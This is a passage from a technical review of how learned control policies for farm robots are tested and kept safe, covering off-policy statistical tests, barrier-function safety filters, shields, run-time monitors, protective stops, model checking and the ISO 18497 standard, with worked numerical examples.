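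The trick is to count some of the old runs more than others. Suppose that at the end of each row the old policy makes a wide turn 80% of the time and a tight turn 20% of the time. Wide turns crush a plant 1% of the time and tight turns 10%. The new policy would make tight turns 60% of the time. Each old tight turn therefore counts three times (60 ÷ 20), and each old wide turn counts half (40 ÷ 80). The weighted damage rate is:

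$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \;+\; 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.10 = 0.064$$

Before the new policy has made any turns, the developers know that it would crush a plant in 6.4% of its turns, compared with 2.8% for the old policy.

These factors are called importance weights. In a longer run, the weight of each step's cost is the product of the ratios so far:

$$C_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t\right]$$

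Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. The soil and plants respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their behaviour cancels out of the ratio. The formula therefore needs nothing from a simulator, and the guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is.

#### A bound that is valid whenever testing stops

The weighted average from a limited number of runs could be low by chance, so Dejavu needs an upper bound. Developers also want to check the bound as data arrive and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid when used this way, because each check is another chance for the bound to be too low by luck.

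Dejavu uses a betting scheme instead. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the new policy's true cost is at the limit. After each run, the gambler's money K changes:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

Y<sub>n</sub> is the run's weighted cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is the limit on the same scale. The stake λ<sub>n</sub> is fixed before the run. The bet makes money when Y<sub>n</sub> is below m and loses money when it is above. If the true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 1/α is at most α. So if the money reaches 40 at any point, the developers can reject the claim that the true cost is at or above the limit, with at most a 2.5% risk of error.

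The clean-run formula is the special case in which the gambler bets the largest possible stake, 1/(1 − m). Each clean run then multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m), so for m = 0.01 the money first passes 20 after 299 clean runs. But one complete failure leaves the gambler with nothing. Dejavu bets at most half that stake, which requires more clean runs but leaves the gambler with some money after a failure.

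Other robot tests can now stop early as well. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a method for comparing two policies. It needed up to 70% less testing than methods with a fixed number of trials.

#### An error budget for all future updates

A robot that gets a new policy every month takes this test again and again, so Dejavu splits one total risk over all the tests. In the simple schedule, test number k, counting from zero, gets this share of the total:

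$$\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

For a total risk of 5%, the first three tests get risks of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. As the risk α shrinks, the data needed grow only with the logarithm of 1/α. The tenth test has a risk of 0.045%, so the gambler has to reach 2,200 instead of the 40 required in the first test, which takes about twice as many runs.

In the full method, if a policy fails its test, the next candidate can use the same data. If a policy passes, its test's share of the risk becomes available to later tests, so in a long series of passes each test's risk settles at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking towards zero. The method also abandons candidates that seem unlikely to pass within the data limit. This rule can reject a safe policy, but it can't cause an unsafe one to pass.

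#### The experiments

In their three simulated tasks, Tangri and Calliess deliberately made the training simulator more optimistic than the one that stood in for the real system:

| Task | How the "real" system differed | "Real" steps used, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, less damping | 9.57 million |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | The same motor range, much less damping, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
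| Crossing a frozen lake on a grid | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Dejavu kept its guarantee in all three tasks, but 20 repeats per task are too few to confirm a 10% risk precisely. Even if none of the 20 repeats produced an unsafe policy, the risk could still be 14%.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on how far the new policy's true cost is below the limit. The running task had a limit of 5. By the paper's formula, a policy with a true cost of 2 needs at least about 710 runs on average to pass the first test, and one with a cost of 4 needs about 2,130. Each test could collect at most 1,024 new runs. A better simulator produces candidates that are further below the limit and so pass sooner, but it can't make the test itself any safer.

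### Would Dejavu's assumptions hold on a farm?

The weights are the weakest part of the estimate. Suppose the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each action in a run. After 50 steps, which take 2.5 seconds at 20 decisions a second, the run's weight is 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. That run counts as much as 117 runs with a weight of 1, so the estimate depends on a few lucky or unlucky runs.

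Dejavu limits the damage in two ways. Training penalises candidates that stray far from the old policy, which keeps the ratios close to 1 but also makes each improvement small. The test also caps the weight at about 2.72, though a ratio of 1.1 at every step would push the weight past that cap after 11 steps. The proof assumes that the weight never exceeds the cap. If it does, the test undercounts the new policy's harm, so an unsafe policy could pass.

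The cap did remove some weight in the experiments, leaving an average of 98% of the total on the frozen lake, 92% among the hazards and 80% in the running task. If the 20% missing from the running task were spread evenly over the run, the test could in theory undercount the cost by as much as 20, against a limit of 5. The deployed policies still met the guarantee when the team measured their true costs, so the actual error was probably much smaller. But for that task, the evidence of safety comes from the experiment rather than from the proof alone. A farm team could at least measure how much weight remains and distrust the test when that amount is low.

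The old policy also has to choose its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. A conventional row follower always steers the same way in the same situation, so its data contain nothing about other choices. No weight can fix that, because the old policy had zero probability of making them. Developers would have to add small random variations to its steering and show that it remains safe. The variations also have to cover whatever the new policy will do. If the old robot never drives faster than 0.5 m/s, its records can't support a policy that drives at 1 m/s.

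People are a harder case because the data may be collected over weeks in which nobody steps into the row. The weighted penalty for hitting a person is then zero for every candidate policy, even one that would never brake. The guarantee would still formally apply, because it limits an average over fields like those in the data, where people are rare. A farmer would want a separate test with dummies.

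Developers also can't use the same field data for training and testing. If they tune the simulator with this month's records, they need new records for the test. They will be tempted to reuse the old ones, since field data are expensive and the simulator always needs tuning.

Finally, the proof assumes that the runs are independent draws from fixed conditions, which Tangri and Calliess name as a limitation. Field conditions change, and a robot working row by row starts each row where it finished the last, so its runs aren't independent.

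A single test is more feasible than the totals in the table suggest. At the limit of 1,024 runs of 1,000 steps each, it takes about 14 hours of driving at 20 decisions a second, so a farm robot could collect the data for one small update in two long days. If both days were dry, the statistical guarantee would be sound, but only for dry days.

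## What can keep the robot within its limits while it works?

Developers can't test a policy in all the conditions it will face, so one that has passed its tests may still command something dangerous. They can add components that check commands or conditions while the robot works and intervene when needed. These components don't rely on the policy being right, but they need accurate measurements, which mud, slip and leaves can make unreliable.

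### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A safety filter changes the policy's action as little as needed to keep the robot within a safe set. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For an arm joint at angle q with an upper limit q<sub>max</sub>, the margin is h = q<sub>max</sub> − q. The filter then enforces:

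$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Here γ is a rate per second, not the discount factor of earlier sections. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Even if the margin always shrinks as fast as allowed, it equals h(0)e<sup>−γt</sup>, which never reaches zero, so a joint that starts within its limit stays within it.

The apple harvester in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* uses γ = 5. As a joint moves toward its limit, the margin h shrinks at the joint's speed, so that speed may be at most 5h. The joint may approach the limit at up to 0.5 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad (about 6°) away, but at only 0.1 rad/s when it is 0.02 rad away.

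From all the allowed actions, the filter chooses the one nearest to the commanded action u<sub>cmd</sub>:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

When a joint is 0.1 rad from its limit, the filter reduces a command of 0.8 rad/s to 0.5 rad/s and leaves a command of 0.3 rad/s unchanged. Each limit on the harvester concerns a single joint, so the filter only has to cap that joint's speed, which takes almost no time to calculate. The commands come from a conventional controller, but the filter would treat a learned policy's commands the same way.

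The harvester's filter keeps three joints within their range, which also stops each arm from hitting its own rail. It doesn't account for branches or people. In the orchard, the arms struck branches, sometimes moving an apple before the suction cup reached it or knocking off an apple the arm was already holding. An arm could also hit a worker at full speed while every joint was far from its limit. The harvester's developers suggest adding barriers around trunks, wires and stakes, and limiting the contact force on leaves. Those barriers would be less reliable than the existing joint limits, because a robot can measure its own joint angles far more easily than it can find a wire behind leaves.

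### Barriers around things the robot has to detect

When a robot can both steer and brake, the nearest allowed action may be a turn. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes an indoor robot that received a constant command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s. Its filter, which uses only a colour camera, steered it around a fixed obstacle and slowed it for a person crossing. Crop rows leave little room to turn, so developers would have to decide when the filter may damage plants.

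A filter also needs a rule for places the robot can't see. In *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), one barrier keeps a drone away from mapped obstacles and another keeps it out of unmapped space. The drone touched no obstacles in several indoor flights. The second barrier would help with the orchard camera that returned no distance for some posts, because a missing reading would no longer count as free space. But leaves under a corn canopy hide so much that a robot with this rule might hardly move.

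The guarantee holds only if at least one allowed action exists at every point in the safe set. For a machine with momentum and weak brakes, it is difficult to find a function h that ensures this. Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, trained a neural network in simulation to provide h for a drone with a laser scanner, then flew the drone in unfamiliar surroundings. The filter switches to a new scan only if the drone is already inside the safe set that the scan describes. Otherwise it keeps the previous scan and estimates how far the drone has moved since. Their proof assumes that the network's output is a valid barrier function for every possible scan. A learned filter can make a policy safer, but its guarantee depends on the filter's own network being correct.

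### What the margin has to include

For a vehicle that must stop for people, the margin is the distance left over after it has stopped:

$$h = D - e - d_{\text{stop}}$$

The robot has to brake when D, the measured distance to the person, falls to d<sub>stop</sub> + e, where d<sub>stop</sub> is the stopping distance and e is the most by which the sensor may overstate the distance to the person. At 3 m/s, the robot tractor from the earlier example needs 2.65 m to stop on dry ground and 3.79 m on wet ground. With a sensor error of up to 0.2 m, it has to brake at a measured distance of 2.85 m on dry ground and 3.99 m on wet ground. A filter set for dry ground would brake 1.14 m too late after rain.

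Delay matters just as much, because a robot with margin h moving at the permitted speed γh covers a distance of γhT during a delay of T seconds. The wheels of the two-wheeling loader responded about 0.24 seconds late, so with γ = 5 it would cover 1.2 times its whole margin before a new command took effect. Developers therefore have to choose a γ well below 1/T, which makes a machine with slow hydraulics approach everything slowly.

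A lost signal is another kind of delay. The apple harvester makes an emergency stop if a joint hasn't reported its position for 500 milliseconds, or if the reading jumps. At 0.5 rad/s, a joint could move 0.25 rad in that time, more than twice the 0.1 rad margin that allowed that speed. The joint's range needs a buffer for this movement, or the stop has to come sooner. If braking locks a tractor's wheels, the wheel sensors show a speed of zero while it slides on, so the filter also needs another measurement of speed.

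Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured what happens when a filter assumes the wrong grip. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a way of finding a margin that takes the future into account. In the form that *CrossSafe* (2026) gives, its value function is:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from state s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. A car approaching a bend too fast to stay on the road may still have a metre of road on each side, but its V is already negative. Sahin and colleagues also assume the worst disturbances within set bounds.

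They trained a network to estimate V for a car that must stay within a corridor, with the friction coefficient as an input. Then they ran the simulated car with right and wrong friction values, 30 times for each combination:

| True friction | Friction assumed by the filter | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
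| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Errors of about 0.10 in the assumed friction were harmless, but errors of 0.30 caused failures in roughly 90% of runs at a true friction of 0.92. The filter also failed when it assumed too little grip, because its corrections suited a more slippery surface. Assuming low friction is safe, though slower, for a robot that only has to stop, but it may be unsafe for one that has to steer away from danger. With a version of the filter that used the worst value of V across a ±10% range of friction, the robot never left the corridor and was only slightly slower.

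The team also put the filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to try to leave the corridor. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. All sessions took place on dry pavement, with assumed friction within 0.12 of the true value. Rain that lowers friction from 0.4 to 0.2 causes an error in the assumed value as large as in the simulations where the filter failed, although a slow tractor uses less of its grip than a racing car.

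### A backup policy that takes over

A shield hands control to a backup policy when the main policy's action looks unsafe. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained both policies for a four-legged robot that walks through furnished rooms using a camera. The main policy heads for a target, and the backup policy only avoids obstacles. A further network, the safety critic, estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle:

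$$Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{ d(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}$$

Here d(s) is the robot's current distance to the nearest obstacle, and s′ is the state that follows action a. Q is the closest the robot will get to any obstacle if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. During training, the team discounts the future and gradually removes the discount, which leads to this formula.

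Suppose the robot is 1 m from a cabinet and the main policy commands it to keep walking. If even the best later actions would bring it as close as 6 cm to the cabinet, Q is 6 cm. This is below a threshold of 10 cm, so the backup policy takes over. Because Q is a distance, the critic can learn from near misses as well as collisions.

A higher threshold doesn't always help. In new simulated rooms, the robot safely reached its target in 68% of runs with a threshold of 5 cm, 79% with 10 cm and 76% with 15 cm. At 15 cm, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from the target and towards a wall, where it got stuck. In one real room, with a 10 cm threshold, the backup policy kept intervening and the robot didn't reach the target in any of three attempts.

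The backup policy also can't stop the robot, because it always moves forward at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s and avoids obstacles by turning. A farm robot among people would need a backup policy that can also stop.

#### What the bound promises

Hsu and colleagues first train in varied simulated rooms, then adjust the policies in a "Lab" stage with realistic room layouts, which are also simulated. This second stage gives a bound on safety in new rooms. The method trains a whole family of policies and picks one at random for each run. With probability at least 1 − δ:

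$$R_{\text{new}} \ge R_{\text{Lab}} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

R<sub>Lab</sub> is the average share of safe runs in the N Lab rooms, and R<sub>new</sub> is the expected share in new rooms. P<sub>0</sub> and P are the probabilities of picking each policy before and after the Lab stage. KL measures how much P differs from P<sub>0</sub>, so a family that adapted strongly to the Lab rooms gets a weaker bound. With δ = 0.01 and no adaptation, the deduction is about 20 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 for 1,000. The team uses a slightly tighter version of the formula.

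| | With the shield | Policies without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of runs without a collision | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Share in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% |
| Real runs without a collision | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The shield clearly helped, but the guarantee still allows collisions in 29% of runs, and the real robot collided in 4 of 30. The bound also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. For a farm robot, meeting that assumption would require training in at least a few hundred fields representative of those where it will work. Simulated fields would do only if they represented the real ones well, and the difference between simulated and real fields is the original problem.

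#### What has followed

Newer filters intervene less abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) contrasts a shield that switches suddenly to the backup action with filters that steer the main policy gradually as the robot nears danger. Gradual correction would suit a sprayer with a half-full tank, since sudden braking makes the liquid surge.

Another group of methods checks the policy itself after training. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials with a wheeled robot. The robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%, apparently mostly because of sensor noise and delays, but its safety rate stayed at about 99%. These trials are much stronger evidence than 30 trials, and they show that safety can carry over even when performance drops.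 However, the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials don't show what would happen in a new place.

### Noticing when the assumptions fail

A filter that assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.4 can't detect on its own when wet ground provides less. A run-time monitor checks such assumptions while the robot works and can slow the robot, call a person or trigger a stop.

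A monitor can detect wheel slip by comparing wheel speed with ground speed measured by satellite positioning or a camera. The difference shows how the ground responds to driving, but not how much grip is left for an emergency stop. A brief, firm brake test at the start of each row would give the robot a better estimate of that grip.

A position monitor can check for jumps larger than the robot could have moved. A robot travelling at 1 m/s with five position readings a second moves 20 cm between readings, so a jump of 1 m probably means the receiver has lost its precise fix. A slow drift into the next row passes this test, and detecting it requires a second source of position data, such as a camera.

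Some robots use a network that measures how much the current view differs from the training data, and they act cautiously when the difference is large. Hsu and colleagues object that such networks learn what counts as unfamiliar only from data, so they may need many examples and may not work in new surroundings. An unfamiliar view also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a field full of flowering weeds may look new but be safe to cross.

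*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2022) uses a network that combines a small under-canopy robot's planned path with its current sensor readings to estimate the probability of failure at each step ahead. Leaves often cause false alarms by briefly covering a sensor without blocking the robot. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) trains a network to distinguish these brief sensor blockages from real obstructions.

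#### How many alarms are real?

The 2022 monitor had a low rate of false detections in a real-time test, but failures are so rare that even at a low rate, most alarms can be false. *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields* (2023) reports that a robot left its crop row completely four times in 4.5 km, or about 4.2 hours at its speed of 0.3 m/s, and a human driver had to bring it back each time. The published accuracy figures exclude these episodes.

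Suppose a monitor checks once a second, catches all four departures and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks. It would raise about 150 false alarms, or 36 an hour. To have no more false alarms than real ones, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.03% per check. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from random errors, but it would also delay the response, and a leaf stuck to the lens would still cause a false alarm.

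The missed-detection rate is harder to measure. Even if the monitor caught all four departures, its true miss rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The 61 collisions that Tommaselli and colleagues recorded in flowering corn would be a better test. If a monitor predicted all of them, its miss rate would be below about 5% at the same confidence level, assuming the collisions are independent. The monitor would also need to measure tilt and slip, because some of those collisions began with a bump or a fallen stalk rather than a misread image.

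A simple check can sometimes stop an error from growing into a failure. *Deep learning-based Crop Row Detection for Infield Navigation of Agri-Robots* (2022) describes how a large steering error turns the camera to an unusual angle, which makes the software misidentify the row. The robot then crosses into the neighbouring row and damages plants. The developers expect the robot to avoid this if it enters the row at an angle of no more than 20°. A monitor could measure that angle and keep the robot from starting the row if it is larger.

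### A stop that bypasses the policy

A protective stop uses a channel independent of the learned policy. Separate software isn't enough for this if both programs use the same sensor.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate stop function for a small nuclear inspection robot. It uses a short program with one rule, which is to stop if an obstacle is within 5 cm. Because the program is so simple, a model checker can examine everything it might do and prove that it follows the rule. The proof covers the decision to stop but not how far the robot rolls afterwards, which matters because a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 5 cm in a twentieth of a second.

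The stop function reads the same laser scan as the navigation software. Another program produces that scan by flattening a three-dimensional measurement into a horizontal slice. If an object is missing from the slice, neither the navigation software nor the stop function can react to it.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of the people the camera misses are also undetectable by the radar, perhaps because they are lying behind a ridge, both fail at least once in 1,000 cases. Two different types of sensor are still better than two copies of the same one, but they reduce misses less than the first calculation suggests. The stop also protects only against what its sensor measures. For example, the lettuce arm's halt function reacts to sudden acceleration but not to a slow push.

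A dedicated sensor can stop a farm robot when it detects an obstacle nearby. According to *From dust to trust* (2025), published by the sensor maker SICK, the Danish firm Agrointelli first fitted its ROBOTTI field robot with optical sensors. Dust, rain, fog and passing birds caused too many false stops, and an operator had to restart the robot each time. Agrointelli then switched to a SICK radar certified for safety functions, which is less sensitive to dust and weather. The radar monitors two zones: an obstacle in the outer zone makes the robot slow gradually to a halt, and one in the inner zone triggers an emergency stop.

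SICK reports fewer false stops but gives no rates, and it has an interest in the result. The certification saves work, because Agrointelli previously had to write and validate its own detection software, but it doesn't set the size of the zones for a particular field. The inner zone has to be at least as long as the stopping distance on the worst ground where the robot may work. For the example tractor, that is 3.79 m plus an allowance for the radar's delay and error.

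The radar is also meant to detect people and ignore plants, which is hard when a person is standing among the plants. A farmer would want to see tests with people partly hidden by a mature crop.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these protections end by stopping the robot, which assumes that a stationary robot is safe. On a slippery slope, as in the earlier downhill example, the robot may not be able to stop. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.3 on a 15° descent, it would slide about 12.7 m from 10 km/h, compared with 1.6 m from 3.6 km/h. It can also lose its steering if the wheels lock. The robot has to slow down before it reaches the slope, because an emergency stop halfway down is too late. A filter based on reachability can slow it in time, because V becomes negative while the robot is still on level ground, provided the friction value is right.

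Field tests on slopes tend to measure climbing. In *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025), a laser-weeding robot climbed the gentlest of three inclines, only partly managed the middle one, and failed on the steepest, where it also strayed too far from its path to resume it. These results help define where the robot can work, but they don't show whether it can stop on the way down or stay in place afterwards.

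Stopping the wheels may also leave another danger in place. A sprayer that halts with its nozzles open beside a worker keeps spraying the worker, and the ultraviolet robot's lamp is just as harmful when the robot is stationary. If an arm has pinned someone against a post, freezing it prolongs the injury. The safe response depends on the hazard, so the sprayer should close its nozzles first, and the arm should release its force in a controlled way. Developers have to design and test each response separately, since a general emergency stop may not include it.

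### What false stops do to users

Salah Issa, a farm safety researcher at the University of Illinois, told AgUpdate in 2023 that a tractor which keeps stopping for no apparent reason saves the farmer no time, because someone has to go and check it. The operator may eventually consider switching off the safety sensors. Issa compares this to people who disconnect the switch that stops a mower's engine when the driver leaves the seat.

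False stops can therefore make a more sensitive detector less safe. Suppose one detector detects 99% of people but stops the robot needlessly so often that the farmer switches the detector off one day in five. If people are equally likely to appear on any day, it protects them in only 79% of encounters. A detector that detects 95% of people and stays on protects more of them, so detection rates alone are not enough to compare the detectors' safety.

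Developers can reduce the temptation by making false stops less disruptive. The farmer could check a camera image on a phone and see that the obstacle was a bird, without walking across the field. But restarting the robot remotely is risky, because the person who caused the stop may be crouching out of the camera's view. It is probably safer for the robot to slow down when it detects something in an outer zone, since a bird will often leave before the robot has to stop.

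SICK also helped design a bracket that prevents users from tampering with ROBOTTI's radar. But if the robot still stops every few minutes, the farmer may go back to driving a tractor, which has no automatic stop.

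## How is the whole machine shown to be safe around people, and what do the rules require?

A farm robot with a well-tested policy and a working emergency stop can still hurt someone in a way its developers never considered. To show that the whole machine is safe, its developers have to list the ways it can injure people, decide how far to reduce each risk, and demonstrate that the parts together achieve those reductions. Safety standards and machinery law build on this procedure, which is much older than learned policies.

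### Hazards and layers of protection

Hazard analysis starts with a list of situations in which the machine could harm someone. Engineers estimate the risk of each one from how severe the injury would be and how likely it is. Adam and colleagues give an example from the list for the ultraviolet strawberry robot. The robot is at the end of a row, a worker approaches from the side, and the robot does not detect the worker until they are less than 3.6 m away. The list gives the severity as critical and the occurrence as probable.

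The lamp is harmful within 3 m, so a worker detected at 3.6 m is 0.6 m from danger. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that machine-safety calculations commonly assume, the worker covers this distance in less than 0.4 seconds. A lamp that takes half a second to switch off would still be on when the worker comes within 3 m.

The best way to reduce a risk is to remove the hazard. If that isn't possible, engineers add guards or automatic protection, and they use warnings only for the risk that remains. The ultraviolet robot has no barrier, so it relies on lights and sounds to warn people, sensors to detect them, and bumpers and emergency stop buttons as a last resort. Anyone close enough to touch the bumpers or a button on the robot is already well inside the 3 m zone, so these do little to protect people from the ultraviolet light, and the sensors have to provide most of the protection.

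### The ultraviolet robot as three linked machines

Adam and colleagues wanted to know, before anyone bought the sensors, how good they had to be. They divided the robot's surroundings into a green zone beyond 7 m, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 m, and a red zone within 3 m. They then described the robot, the detector and the person each as a state machine, which is a set of possible conditions with rules for moving between them.

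In the model, the robot is driving along a row, changing rows or paused, and it spends ten times as long driving along rows as changing between them. The person is out of range or in the green, yellow or red zone. The detector reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone. A determined person always moves into the next zone towards the robot. Someone who knows the risk enters the green and yellow zones with probability 0.5 each and the red zone with probability 0.3. For a cautious person who doesn't know the risk, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5.

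All three machines follow a shared clock. At each tick, the person may move, the detector may notice the person, and the robot pauses if it does. Software translates the diagrams into a form that PRISM, a model checker, can analyse. The team then asks PRISM for this probability:

$$P_{=?}\big[\,F\,(\text{person} = \text{red} \,\wedge\, \text{robot} = \text{changing rows} \,\wedge\, \text{ticks} = t)\,\big]$$

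F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". The result is the probability that, t ticks after the start, the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. Repeating the query for different values of t shows how the danger develops during an encounter. These results don't give the risk for a whole night or season, which also depends on how often people come near the robot.

### A tenfold and a hundredfold reduction

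The team compared three detectors:

| Detector | Detects a person beyond 7 m | Detects a person at 3–7 m | Risk compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken | 0% | 0% | Unchanged |
| Ordinary | 40% | 70% | About 10 times lower |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times lower |

The probability of injury was above 0.1 without a working detector and above 0.01 with the ordinary detector. People who knew the risk were safer whichever detector was used, but awareness alone did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A farm can't make up for a poor detector by training its workers, and visitors won't have had the training.

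The last column corresponds to safety integrity levels (SILs) from the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508. Each of the four levels allows one-tenth the probability, compared with the level below, that a protection fails when someone needs it. Adam and colleagues equate the tenfold reduction with SIL 1 and the hundredfold reduction with SIL 2. This is useful as a design target, but it doesn't make the detector a SIL 2 device, because the standard also covers how developers design, build and check the hardware and software, which the model does not cover.

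A simpler calculation shows how heavily the result depends on the assumed detection rates. It gives the detector one chance to notice a person in each of the two outer zones and assumes that its misses are independent. The ordinary detector then misses the person both times in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of encounters, and the better one in 0.01%. Compared with having no detector, the better one would reduce the risk ten-thousandfold. That is a hundred times the reduction in the team's model, which uses the same detection rates but treats time and movement differently.

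If fog lowers the better detector's detection rate to 60%, as in the earlier example, the detector misses the person both times in 16% of encounters, so the reduction is only about sixfold. If the fog hides the same people both times, the detector misses 40% of them and the reduction is 2.5-fold. Nobody can tell which figure applies to a real strawberry tunnel without measuring detection there.

For robots that work alongside soft-fruit pickers, Guevara, Khalid and colleagues also use probabilistic model checking to examine how failures in parts of the safety system affect the risk of injury. Such an analysis can show which detection rate is most important to measure, even before anyone has measured it.

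### Checking the same rules on a working robot

The group that developed the ultraviolet model has since moved from checking models in advance to checking the robot as it works, an approach it first described in a 2024 conference paper. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) includes both kinds of check in one procedure that runs from the first hazard list to daily operation.

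*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers that apply mathematical verification to robots. Of these, 130 used model checking and 24 used run-time verification. Only 31 dealt with a robot that had at least one learned component, although the number is growing.

The later ultraviolet robot has a separate safety controller with fixed rules. Its response depends on where the person is and whether they have had training:

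| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down | Switch off the lamp and stop |
| Red | Switch off the lamp and stop | Switch off the lamp and stop |

This is a sensible compromise between safety and getting the work done, but it adds another way to fail. If the robot mistakes a visitor in the yellow zone for a trained worker, it slows down and leaves the lamp on.

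A model checker took seconds to prove that the controller completes every response within two time units of a detection. The proof assumes that the detector's report changes at most once per time unit. Safety also depends on how long that unit is. If it were one second, the proof would still be correct, but an untrained person detected at 6 m and walking at 1.6 m/s could be 2.8 m from the robot, inside the red zone, by the time the lamp had to be off.

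For run-time verification, the team writes each rule in a restricted form of English, and software turns it into a small program that runs on the robot. If the robot breaks a rule or is about to, the program can stop it, raise an alert or put it into a safe state. This would catch a lamp that switches off too slowly. But each rule takes effect only after a detection, so a program that checks only these rules can't respond to a person the detector has missed.

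The team plans to use operating records, including those of near misses, to correct the original model. This could eventually replace the assumed detection rates with measured ones, although the robot's records won't include near misses that no sensor detects.

#### Why 94% accuracy isn't a 94% detection rate

The robot's camera system classified 94% of its laboratory data correctly. Adam and colleagues conclude that this is well above the 70% they need, a threshold taken from the earlier model. But that threshold applies to the chance of detecting a person who is there, which can be much lower than classification accuracy.

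Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show a person. A detector that finds the person in only 50 of those and raises no false alarms classifies 950 images correctly, so its accuracy is 95% even though it misses half the people. The team's test set may have been much better balanced, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detector meets the threshold.

The team also simulated the safety system in Gazebo, tested it outdoors, and ran the robot through a simulated ultraviolet treatment in a plastic-covered growing tunnel. The published results include no detection rate from the field. Science Norway's *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, an opinion piece about work at the same Norwegian university, recommends this order of testing, from simulation to the laboratory to a controlled field. It also warns that simulation and laboratory tests can create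 false confidence.

### What ISO 18497 asks for

ISO 18497 is the main international safety standard for automated farm machines. The four parts of its 2024 edition cover general design, obstacle protection, the zones where a machine works autonomously, and verification and validation. Verification means checking that the machine meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it is safe in its intended use, which depends on the assumptions about crops, weather and bystanders.

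Two British test procedures show what this can involve in practice. The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) wrote them for a demonstration of how to test farm robots. In the *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), testers record whether the robot detects each human target or obstacle and, where possible, when and at what distance. They also note the angle, the lighting and how much of the target is hidden. The results include a detection rate for each scenario and an overall rate.

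The separate rates matter because an overall rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a robot detects 100 of 100 people standing in the open, 95 of 100 walking at dusk and 45 of 100 crouching behind leaves. Its overall rate is 80%, which would pass a 70% threshold, but it misses more than half of the crouching people.

This procedure could supply the numbers missing from the ultraviolet model. By the clean-run formula, nine detections in nine independent trials support a detection rate above 70% at 95% confidence, while a rate above 99% takes 299 trials without a miss. Both trial counts are for a single scenario. Checking the model's figure for the ordinary detector at 3 to 7 m would therefore take fairly few trials, but checking the better detector in fog, at dusk and behind leaves would take very many. The ultraviolet robot works at night, so daytime trials would provide little evidence.

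ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) covers what happens after detection. Testers record the robot's reaction time, whether it stops or steers away, and the distance that remains. They also save video, sensor logs and the robot's path. The procedure cites ISO 13855, a standard for calculating safe distances from machines, as the basis for the stopping margin.

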